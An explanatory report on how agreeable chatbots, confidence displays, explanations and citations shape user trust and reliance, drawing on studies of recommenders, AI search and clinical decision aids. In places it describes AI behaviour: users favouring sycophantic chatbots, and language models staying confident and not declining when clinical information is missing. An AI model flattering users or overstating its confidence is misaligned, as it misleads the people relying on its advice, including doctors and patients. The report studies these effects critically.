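A large minority of people do choose a less agreeable chatbot. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabeled chatbots (agreeable, neutral and challenging), then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the agreeable chatbot, and the rest split fairly evenly between the other two. That majority is narrow, given a margin of error of about 4 points, but a team that had to release one version would still choose the agreeable one.

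Most people still chose the agreeable chatbot after trying all three styles. They tended to say it had understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the participants who called sycophantic models objective had seen only one kind of reply. Comparing styles may make agreement easier to recognize, although people may also have been justifying a choice they had already made.

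Ratings also depend on what users are asked. Hall and Hart's participants favoured the validating chatbot when asked which they liked or would use again, but the challenging chatbot did better when they were asked how much they had learned. In the choice experiment, people who picked different chatbots were about equally likely to say that theirs gave the most useful advice. A company that asks only whether users enjoyed a conversation or would come back will therefore reward agreement more than one that also asks how much they learned, though none of these questions measures whether the advice was good.

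## Confidence displays in recommender systems and search

A confidence display can change how much users trust advice without changing the advice, whereas an agreeable chatbot earns trust through the advice itself. Recommender systems, which predict what a person will want to watch, read or buy, are a good place to study this because users often find out later whether the prediction was right.

### How a recommender estimates its confidence

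Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts how someone will rate a film by averaging the ratings it got from "neighbours", people whose past ratings resemble theirs. The system's confidence in a prediction is a separate number from the predicted rating. Shani, Rokach and colleagues point out in *Investigating Confidence Displays for Top-N Recommendations* that a system can be 99% sure that a user will give a film three stars, or only 10% sure that the user will give it five.

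A simple measure of confidence in a film recommendation is how many ratings the film has. Another is how similar the user is to the people whose ratings the system used. A news site might instead use the share of one story's readers who went on to read another. If 300 of 1,000 readers did so, the share is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 33%. If 3 of 10 did, the share is still 30%, but the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. If the site displays only "30%", users can't tell how precise the estimate is.

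Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2023), in *A Lightweight Method for Modeling Confidence in Recommendations with Learned Beta Distributions*, write that most recommenders show no confidence because existing methods are inaccurate, complicated or computationally demanding. They instead use a beta distribution, a curve over the possible ratings with two parameters, α and β. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average is α/(α + β), and the curve narrows as α + β grows. With α = 8 and β = 2, the average is 0.8, or 4.2 on a scale of one to five stars, with a standard deviation of about half a star. With α = 80 and β = 20, the average is the same, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.16 stars.

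Coscrato and Bridge, in *Estimating and Evaluating the Uncertainty of Rating Predictions and Top-n Recommendations*, suggest that uncertainty estimates can increase users' trust or help decide which recommendations need an explanation. Accurate estimates should also lower trust in weak recommendations.

Users also have to understand the display. Shani and colleagues showed 32 engineering students several designs, including traffic lights, bars like a phone's signal strength, and a slot machine with smiling faces. The students most often read the confidence level correctly from a simple up or down arrow and from a fuel gauge. They did worst with a row of stars in which the coloured part marked the range of likely ratings, perhaps because it looked like an ordinary five-star rating.

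### Which explanations made people want to see a film

Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, ran one of the first large comparisons of ways to justify a recommendation. Seventy-eight users of MovieLens, the University of Minnesota's film-recommendation site, saw 21 explanations for a recommended film and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to see it.

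A histogram of the neighbours' ratings, with the good ratings grouped together and the bad ones grouped together, scored highest, at 5.25. A statement that MovieLens had been right 80% of the time came second, at 5.19. A percentage showing the system's confidence in the particular prediction scored 4.71, not far above the roughly 4.5 for a recommendation with no supporting data. Some explanations scored lower than no explanation, including the film's average rating among all users, at 3.94.

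The question measured persuasion, so a team that followed the scores would have chosen the grouped histogram without knowing whether people enjoyed the films it persuaded them to see. Herlocker and colleagues tried to find out in a second study, in which MovieLens users reported on films they had watched. They couldn't detect any improvement in users' decisions when explanations were available, but 86% of the users surveyed wanted the site to add the explanations.

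### Promotion and accurate judgment

*Explaining Recommendations* (Bilgic and Mooney, 2005) criticized this kind of study for addressing the wrong question. An explanation can promote an item, by making people more eager to try it, or help them judge how much they will like it. Bilgic and Mooney called the second goal satisfaction, because a reader who can judge a book in advance is more likely to end up with one they like. Promotion may sell more books at first, but they expected users to lose trust in a system that oversells.

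Their test used LIBRA, a book recommender, and went as follows:

1. The user rates some books, and LIBRA picks one to recommend.
2. The user sees an explanation for the recommendation, without the book's title or author, and predicts a rating from 1 to 5.
3. The user does the same with two other explanations for the same book.
4. The user reads about the book on its Amazon page and rates it again.

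The rating in step 2 or 3 should match the one in step 4 if an explanation helps people judge the book, but will be too high if it promotes the book. Bilgic and Mooney tested three kinds of explanation. The neighbour explanation was the grouped histogram that had won Herlocker and colleagues' comparison. The keyword explanation listed the words in the book's description that raised its score most. The influence explanation listed the books whose ratings by the user most affected the recommendation, which LIBRA found by removing each rating and recalculating the score.

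Thirty-four people, mostly students at the University of Texas at Austin, rated 53 book recommendations. After they read about the books, their ratings averaged 3.75, with a standard deviation of 1.02.

| Explanation | Average predicted rating | Average error | Standard deviation of error | Correlation with later rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 4.49 | +0.74 | 1.21 | −0.02 |
| Influence | 3.75 | 0.00 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
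| Keywords | 3.75 | 0.00 | 1.15 | 0.34 |

The histogram made people overestimate how much they would like the books by an average of 0.74 points. It also barely helped them predict which books they would like, since the correlation between their predicted and actual ratings was close to zero. This is probably because LIBRA recommended books that the neighbours had liked, so nearly every histogram looked good. Subtracting 0.74 from each prediction would remove the average error, but the predictions would still be useless for choosing between books.

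With the other two explanations, readers' estimates were right on average but inaccurate for individual books. Overestimates and underestimates cancelled out with the influence explanation, but the typical error on a single book was 1.38 points. The histogram's typical error, including its upward bias, was only slightly larger, about 1.42 (the square root of 0.74² + 1.21²). Only with the keyword explanation did estimates correlate significantly, in the statistical sense, with later ratings. Even then, the typical error of 1.15 was larger than the 1.02 from guessing the average rating, 3.75, for every book, although a reader wouldn't know that average in advance.

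The study was small, and participants gave their second ratings after reading a book's Amazon page rather than the book. Because the page is meant to sell the book, those ratings may also have been too high, in which case the histogram inflated the first ratings by more than 0.74. The evidence for this bias is fairly strong despite the small sample, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.1 if each rating counts as independent. The evidence for the ranking of the other two explanations is weaker.

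A team that asked readers how much they expected to like each book would have released the histogram, which scored highest by a wide margin. It could have found the problem just by asking the same readers to rate the books again later and comparing the two ratings. Many companies could do this, since they already ask customers to rate what they have bought. But customers who decide against a book never rate it, so the company would learn about overselling and miss the good books that an explanation put people off.

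### Predictions that change the ratings

Later ratings are a good check only if the display hasn't influenced them too. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) found in *Is seeing believing?* that MovieLens users tended to rate films towards the displayed prediction, whether or not it was accurate.

Lecture slides from the University of Michigan describe an experiment in which researchers randomly raised some predicted film ratings, lowered others and left the rest alone. Users' own ratings moved in the same direction as the changes. When people rated a film again, they gave the same rating about 60% of the time, and they were more consistent when the screen showed an accurate prediction.

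Showing users a predicted rating before they give their own can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 people would each give a film three stars, but the site predicts four, and seeing the prediction persuades half of them to give four. The average error falls from 1 star to 0.5, although the prediction is no better. The inflated ratings then enter the data used for later predictions, which can keep those predictions somewhat too high.

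However, Cosley and colleagues found that users could detect systems that manipulated predictions, and Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, a news item on the research, adds that users lose trust in such systems over time. A team that maximized trust over a long enough period would therefore have had a reason to show accurate predictions. Users are well placed to notice inaccurate predictions about films because they know what they thought of the ones they have seen.

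### OkCupid's false match percentages

The dating site OkCupid calculates a match percentage for each pair of users from their answers to questions about themselves and what they want in a partner. In July 2014 its co-founder Christian Rudder revealed in a blog post, *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, that the site had tested the displayed score by telling some badly matched pairs that they were excellent matches and some well-matched pairs that they were poor ones.

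Rudder wanted to know whether the percentage predicted compatibility or whether people got on because the site had told them they would. Users sent more first messages to people the site presented as good matches. The table gives the chance that a first message led to a conversation of at least four messages.

| True match | Site displayed 30% | Site displayed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
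| 90% | 16% | 20% |

Showing a poorly matched pair a 90% match instead of 30% raised their chance of having a conversation by 7 percentage points. Among pairs shown 30%, true 90% matches were 6 points more likely to talk than poor matches. The calculation therefore carried some information, but the displayed number mattered about as much.

A team that maximized conversations would have shown every pair a 90% match score. Each pair would have been more likely to talk, at least until users caught on, but the score would no longer have helped anyone decide whom to write to. Four messages are also weak evidence of a good relationship, and Rudder's figures don't show whether the mismatched pairs were glad to have met.

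Rudder argued that internet users are experimented on all the time, because that is how websites work. Critics replied that testing two page layouts is different from lying to people about the one thing they came to the site to learn. Users hadn't agreed to take part, and some may have spent time on, and had hopes for, people OkCupid considered unsuitable. The law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that OkCupid, like Facebook in its experiment on users' emotions, had broken a Maryland law on human-subjects research. OkCupid did tell participants the correct percentages afterwards.

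It could have learned much of this without lying, by hiding the score from some pairs and showing others their true score. The first group's conversations would have tested whether the calculation predicted anything, and comparing the two groups would have measured the effect of displaying the score.

### Whether honest confidence displays help

The OkCupid test shows that people respond to a false score, but it doesn't show that a true one improves their choices. McNee, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Confidence Displays and Training in Recommender Systems*, added a warning to MovieLens for films with few ratings. One die meant a low risk that the prediction was wrong, and two dice meant a high risk. Participants chose films in scenarios that called for more or less caution.

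Shani and colleagues report that participants made sensible use of the dice that marked risky films. They avoided the marked films when the scenario called for caution and looked for them when it called for risk. In the neutral scenario, they looked up information about the risky films but avoided choosing them.

But novices were less likely than experienced users to notice, understand and use the confidence display, and training experienced users to use it greatly reduced their satisfaction with MovieLens. The training may have made them aware of how little evidence lay behind some predictions, or they may have disliked having to do it. Shani and colleagues also report that trained users thought the recommendations were more accurate when the display was on, which fits the second explanation better. Either way, a team that judged the feature by satisfaction would have dropped the training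 and lost much of the display's benefit.

Shani and colleagues then ran their own test with 160 volunteers, mostly students. Participants judged whether suggested tags suited a photograph and whether suggested films were related to a given film. Some suggestions came with a confidence display, which usually showed high confidence for relevant suggestions and low confidence for irrelevant ones.

The displays didn't make people significantly more accurate in either task, and they slowed people down. Participants who correctly recognized relevant tags took over 30 seconds with a display and under 25 without one. But the feature would have looked like a modest success in a satisfaction survey, because 22% of participants said the displays had helped them and another 36% said they had "somewhat" helped.

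In 10% of the queries, the researchers gave an irrelevant suggestion a high confidence score. People then called it relevant more often and answered "don't know" less often, by nearly the same amount, so the false score seems to have influenced mainly those who were unsure. It had less effect on people who had judged suggestions without a confidence display in the first half of the experiment, because that practice made them more willing to trust their own judgment.

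These tasks were easy, because anyone can see whether "beach" suits a photograph of a beach. Shani and colleagues think a confidence display might help more with hotels or news stories, where people can't judge a recommendation until they have tried it. False confidence would presumably do more harm there too.

### Links and highlighting in AI search

Search engines now write answers as well as list pages, and users often can't tell whether an answer is right. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how the presentation of these answers affects trust. In March and April 2024, 4,927 American adults each read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI search feature, and everyone saw the same wording.

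Li and Aral randomly assigned people to see answers presented in different ways. One group saw answers with clickable source links. Another saw statements highlighted in green if they had support online and in orange if they conflicted with other sources. A third saw the percentage of users who had supposedly found the information helpful, which was a random number. They measured trust as the average of five ratings, from 1 to 7, of how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy the answer seemed.

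| Presentation | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Source links | No links | +0.09 |
| One invalid link | All links valid | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Highlighting | No highlighting | −0.16 |
| Orange highlighting only | Orange and green | −0.34 |
| Helpful to 5–35% of users | Helpful to 65–95% | −0.21 |
| Explanation of how AI search works | No explanation | −0.01 (not significant) |

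The gain from links is small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. It is also less certain than the paper's main analysis suggests, because that analysis treats each person's nine ratings as independent. When Li and Aral instead compared the result with those from randomly reshuffling people among the groups, the p-value was 0.03, which is significant but only moderately strong evidence. The effect of highlighting was well beyond chance in both analyses.

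The researchers made some answers' links invalid by replacing one link with a broken one or with a link to an irrelevant page. People trusted these answers about as much as those with valid links. The 95% confidence interval includes a loss of trust of up to about 0.05 points, roughly half of what links add, so people may have penalized bad links slightly. Those who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer, but Li and Aral found no sign that the extra time helped them notice invalid ones. LMArena's voters, who rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, may also have failed to notice which citations were bad.

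The inflation question provides a more troubling example, which the researchers hadn't planned. Google's answer wrongly recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly raised trust in this answer, even though the source's title was enough to raise doubts about it.

A team that maximized trust would therefore add links without checking them, since valid links cost more to provide and don't raise trust measurably more than invalid ones. Li and Aral also conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, which would lead the team to remove it. But nobody in the experiment saw green highlighting alone. If people saw the two versions equally often, the figures imply that orange and green together left trust almost unchanged, while orange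 alone lowered it by about 0.33. The team might then gain the most trust by highlighting only the supported statements, which would be accurate but would hide every warning from users.

Lower trust was probably the right response to orange highlighting. Li and Aral added it by hand to claims for which they had found conflicting evidence, so it reflected that evidence rather than the model's own confidence. But they asked people to rate whole answers, so the experiment measured how much trust fell without showing whether readers doubted the orange sentences in particular or the whole answer. Lee and See call this distinction the specificity of trust.

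People who saw highlighted answers also spent about five seconds less on each one than people who saw plain text, so the highlighting didn't lead them to look more closely. This may be partly because the researchers had removed the source links from the highlighted answers, so people couldn't click through to check an orange sentence.

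## Confidence displays in medical decision aids

Doctors and patients usually find out much later than film viewers whether advice was right, if at all. Some medical decision aids therefore show a confidence score or the reasons for their advice to help users decide when to rely on it.

To test whether such a display works, researchers must include some wrong advice. If all the advice is right, anything that makes people agree with it more often also makes them more accurate. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers acknowledge that they tested only correct advice. The explanations may have improved people's judgment or just made them agree more often.

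### Percentages and reasons

*The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance* (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015) recorded how seven clinicians diagnosed fictional patients with balance disorders, in which none specialized. The clinicians entered each patient's details into a mock-up program, which suggested a diagnosis with a confidence percentage either above 75% or below 30%. About half the suggestions were wrong. Four clinicians also saw all the facts that supposedly supported the diagnosis, while the other three saw only the examination results.

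| | All supporting facts | Examination results only |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 12 of 13 | 9 of 12 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 11 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
| Correct decisions | 16 of 28 | 14 of 24 |
| Clinicians whose trust rose | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |

Clinicians who saw the fuller explanation accepted more of the program's suggestions, both correct and incorrect, so they made correct decisions about as often as the others (57% and 58%). One accepted a wrong diagnosis, saying, "I guess this thing knows more than me." Clinicians who saw only examination results tended to assume that the program had ignored the patient's history, and sometimes rejected a correct diagnosis.

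The confidence percentages had little effect. Clinicians accepted 21 of 26 suggestions shown with high confidence and 18 of 26 shown with low confidence. Giving the percentages little weight did not make their decisions worse, because the researchers had made high-confidence suggestions wrong as often as low-confidence ones. The experiment therefore can't show what effect accurate percentages would have had. With seven participants, the evidence for an effect of the fuller explanation is only suggestive.

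### Rating advice and following it

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran a much larger experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays and short case histories, and received a suggested diagnosis for each patient. Six suggestions were right and two were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

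Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought an AI had given it. They rated incorrect advice roughly one point lower than correct advice. The other physicians rated incorrect advice only 0.4 points lower, and the supposed source made no significant difference to their ratings.

The source didn't significantly affect either group's diagnoses, but wrong advice did a lot of damage.

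| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with right advice | about 90% | about 75% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | about 50% | about 38% |
| Wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong | 28% | 42% |
| Right diagnosis both times the advice was wrong | 28% | 17% |

The accuracy figures are calculated from the shares in the last two rows and the reported gaps of 40 and 38 points between right and wrong advice. Nobody made a diagnosis without advice, so the gaps combine the benefit of right advice with the harm from wrong advice.

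Radiologists rated AI advice lower but relied on it just as much. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings didn't reflect what the radiologists thought. The physicians also saw the advice before forming their own view, which may have led them to look for evidence that supported it. A hospital that surveyed these radiologists would find them sceptical of AI and might wrongly conclude that overreliance wasn't a risk.

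Such ratings also vary between studies. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice. They were most accurate when AI advice came with markings on the X-ray, but this study, too, used only correct advice.

Experience reduces overreliance but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Dratsch et al.) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The ten right suggestions were some evidence of reliability, but too few to rule out an error rate of even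 20%, since a system with that error rate gets ten in a row right about 11% of the time.

### Doctors' confidence in their own decisions

A decision aid can also make clinicians more confident in their own decisions without improving those decisions. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics were significantly more confident with an aid that let them inspect its reasoning, but not significantly more accurate. Among the seven junior clinicians, average confidence was 3.69 out of 5 with the aid and 3.00 without it.

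*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that after radiology residents reading mammograms saw an AI's output, their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings and their classification in 9.7%. Some of these changes may come from looking at the images twice, since no group did a second reading without the AI.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians using an aid for diagnosing autism were right 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence didn't depend on whether the aid was right. But physicians in Gaube and colleagues' experiment were less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, and *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, cites other studies in which wrong advice lowered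 people's confidence. Doctors who follow bad advice may therefore still have doubts that a good display could reinforce.

### Heatmaps and biased models

An explanation could be especially useful if it showed that a model was using the wrong evidence. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians used symptoms, test results and chest X-rays to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

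The AI gave each diagnosis a score from 0 to 100. When a score was 50 or higher, half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*. Every clinician was to see three cases with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, gave high pneumonia scores to patients aged 80 or over.

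Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each model added or subtracted, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Scores only | Scores and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heatmaps reduced the harm from biased models by 2.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 better, so a moderate benefit is still possible. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These highlights were a warning, but only to a clinician who recognized that a highlighted bone meant the model was estimating the patient's age. Jabbour says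 in the article that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

If these figures are taken at face value, a model with heatmaps would improve average accuracy only if its bias affected fewer than about a third of patients, since 4.4/(4.4 + 9.1) is 0.33. Without heatmaps, the limit is about a fifth. Even below these limits, patients in the affected group would get worse diagnoses, which would not be visible in the average.

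Heatmaps may not add much even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with an AI prediction. With both a prediction and a heatmap, it was 88.5%, which wasn't a significant increase over the prediction alone.

### Calibrated trust without better decisions

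A confidence score can lead people to trust a system at the right times without improving their decisions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports this result from a non-medical experiment with 72 online workers. Participants used census data, such as age and occupation, to predict whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. After 20 practice rounds, they made 40 predictions, and each time could keep their own answer or switch to the AI's. They earned a bonus for right answers and lost money for wrong ones.

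Some participants saw a message saying how often the AI's predictions were correct for similar people, such as "9 times out of 10." The researchers had checked that these numbers were accurate. Participants who saw the numbers switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch less often when it was below 60%. Participants who didn't see the numbers switched about equally often at every confidence level.

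But the scores didn't significantly improve the accuracy of final answers. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI, and they were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level. When the AI's confidence score was low, the case was usually hard for people too, so rejecting its answer didn't help. When the score was high, people had usually reached the same answer already.

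Suppose an aid gives one diagnosis for each of 200 patients, and its scores are perfectly calibrated. It displays 90% confidence for half of the patients and 60% for the other half. The table shows how many correct diagnoses the aid and two doctors working alone made. One doctor has much the same information as the aid, while the other has information the aid lacks, such as the findings of a physical examination.

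| | Aid | Doctor with similar information | Doctor with extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients at 90% | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| 100 patients at 60% | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Total alone | 150 | 130 | 140 |
| Total if the doctor follows the aid only at 90% | – | 140 | 160 |

Both doctors do better by following the aid when it shows 90% confidence and using their own judgment when it shows 60%. But the doctor with similar information would do better still by always following the aid, which gets 150 cases right. Only the doctor with extra information outperforms the aid by switching, even though this doctor's own judgment was less accurate than the aid overall.

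Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants extra information by hiding people's marital status from the AI. This lowered the AI's accuracy on a separate test from 84% to only 83%, so the extra fact probably added little. They also tested an explanation that showed how each attribute had affected the prediction. It didn't help people decide when to switch, but only nine people saw it.

### A displayed 90% that is right 70% of the time

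The displayed score also has to be accurate for the doctor's own patients. A score that is accurate at the hospital where researchers developed the aid can be misleading at another hospital because the disease is less common there.

Suppose that half the patients tested for pneumonia at the first hospital have it. Among those with a displayed score of 90%, nine have pneumonia for every one who doesn't. Since the odds before the X-ray were 1 to 1, the findings behind the score must multiply the odds by nine. At a second hospital, only a fifth of tested patients have pneumonia, so the odds start at 1 to 4. The same findings raise them to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%, but the aid still displays 90%. (This assumes that pneumonia produces the same findings equally often at both hospitals, and likewise for patients without it.)

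Among 100 patients at the second hospital with a displayed score of 90%, about 70 have pneumonia. A doctor who examines them without the aid would diagnose about 80 correctly. A doctor who believes the display would expect the aid to do better, but following it would give about 30 patients a wrong diagnosis instead of 20. If the aid had displayed 70%, the doctor would have had reason not to defer to it.

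A doctor who would be right about only 60 of these patients should follow the aid whichever number it displays. But the number can still affect what happens next. If the hospital orders a second test whenever the chance of error is above 20%, nobody gets one when the aid displays 90%, but when it displays 70%, every patient does, including the 30 with a wrong diagnosis.

A hospital can find the problem by testing the aid's calibration on recent patients whose diagnoses it has since confirmed. Ten patients with a 90% score would be too few, because even if the score were accurate, there would be a 7% chance that the aid was right about seven or fewer. If the aid is right about 70 of 100, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 60% to 78%, which excludes 90%. The hospital could then relabel the score as 70%. This would correct the display without making the aid any better at telling sick patients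 from healthy ones, and the hospital would have to check again if its patients or the software changed.

Explanations may also need checking at each hospital. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined a system that grades surgeons' technique and explains its grades. The system's explanations of its needle-handling grades were more reliable for one group of surgeons at the hospital whose data had trained it, equally reliable for both groups at a second hospital, and more reliable for the other group at a third.

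A decision aid can show high confidence when it is wrong, even for patients it was designed for. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those classifications had low uncertainty scores, which would have encouraged the experts to accept them.

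*When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that language models remain highly confident when clinical information is missing, and don't decline to answer when the evidence is insufficient. Testing a model on complete case descriptions could therefore make it look better calibrated than it would be in a clinic where records are incomplete.

### Doctors with language models

Trials with language models have found both large benefits and overreliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in summer 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictional patients. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output.

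For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians had an average diagnostic score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors did no harm on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the affected ones by about 28 points. Training and voluntary use didn't prevent overreliance, though the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

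*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% without a language model to 82.6% with one. Beneficial changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. Physicians adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right. They resisted wrong answers from the model 64.6% of the time when their own answer was right, which means they gave up a right answer in about a third of these cases. The physicians also judged whether the cited sources supported each answer, and these judgments were significantly related to whether answers were correct. Doctors who read the sources may benefit more from citations than LMArena's voters did.

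In contrast, dermatologists using a different kind of decision aid relied on it too little. According to *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, they adopted right advice in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where they had initially been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 487 of the 569 where they had initially been right. They corrected 139 errors and introduced 82, a net gain of 57 correct diagnoses. At the rates in the language-model study, they would have corrected about 890 and introduced about 201, a net gain of 689. A display that only raised these dermatologists' trust might therefore have improved care.

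These studies used test cases, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, looked for signs that physicians were copying the assessments of a chatbot that had prepared the referral. A classifier could barely tell assisted physicians' notes from unassisted physicians' notes. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether physicians would have noticed a wrong assessment.

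### Step-by-step reasons

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a display can improve decisions. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real patients from scans and short descriptions. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

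| Format | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct as well as the diagnosis. For the list, the last two columns refer to the first diagnosis.)

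The ranked list shows several possible diagnoses, as doctors are taught to consider. But radiologists who saw it usually followed its first suggestion even when that was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options can give the impression that no other diagnosis is possible.

Radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, even though step-by-step reasoning led to accuracy 9.7 points higher than the list did. A hospital that chose a format by asking doctors how helpful it was could easily have picked one that led to lower accuracy.

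Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice the model's mistakes. The comparison with the list supports this, but the comparison with the single diagnosis doesn't, because radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often in both groups. Step-by-step reasoning's advantage over the single diagnosis may come partly from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the model was right. It wasn't significant when they included only cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were both right in every format or both wrong in every format, but this excluded many of the cases where the AI made a difference.

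GPT-4, now an old model, was already more accurate alone than any of the groups of radiologists. As models improve, doctors will have fewer errors to catch. A display that makes doctors more willing to agree with the model will then look better on average, even though it also makes them less likely to catch the errors that remain.

The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that clinicians' trust matched what the AI could do in 11 of 57 studies. Confidence signals, relevant explanations and feedback on the AI's performance all seemed to help. Three of the 11 also reported problems such as overreliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

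### What patients can judge

Patients usually have less medical knowledge than doctors with which to check an AI's answer, though they know more about their own symptoms. In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, lay readers rated the trustworthiness of doctors' answers at 3.85 out of 5 on average, the AI's low-accuracy answers at 4.06, and its high-accuracy answers at 4.26. Higher accuracy raised the AI's rating by only 0.2 points, about the same as the gap between its low-accuracy answers and the doctors' answers.

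Another 100 people read the answers with a randomly chosen label that attributed all of them to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label increased trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy ones. Three physicians who knew which answers came from the AI rated them as significantly less accurate than the doctors' answers, while ratings from six others who didn't know showed no significant difference. Some of this contrast may come from differences between the two groups of physicians.

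Readers in the study were about as inclined to seek medical attention after a low-accuracy answer (3.66 out of 5) as after a high-accuracy one (3.56). None of the answers had a confidence score, so the study can't show whether one would have helped. Such a score would be most useful to patients if it helped them decide when to see a doctor, much as hedged replies led people to look up the answer in Zhou and colleagues' capital-cities experiment.

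## Measuring whether trust is deserved

Teams can adjust ratings to reduce bias, as LMArena's style control does by removing some of the effect of length and formatting from votes. But an adjusted vote is still the opinion of someone who may not have checked the answer. To find out whether trust is deserved, a team has to compare what users believe or do with whether the product was right. The methods below differ mainly in how the team learns the truth and how much time and money that takes.

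### Reliance rates

The most direct method is to record whether each answer was right and whether the user accepted it. Accepting can mean adopting a diagnosis, keeping a piece of code or acting on advice. Suppose a team tests two designs of an assistant on the same 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| | Design 1 | Design 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 | 72 |
| Right answers rejected | 4 | 8 |
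| Wrong answers accepted | 15 | 5 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 5 | 15 |
| All answers accepted | 91 | 77 |
| Overreliance (share of wrong answers accepted) | 75% | 25% |
| Underreliance (share of right answers rejected) | 5% | 10% |

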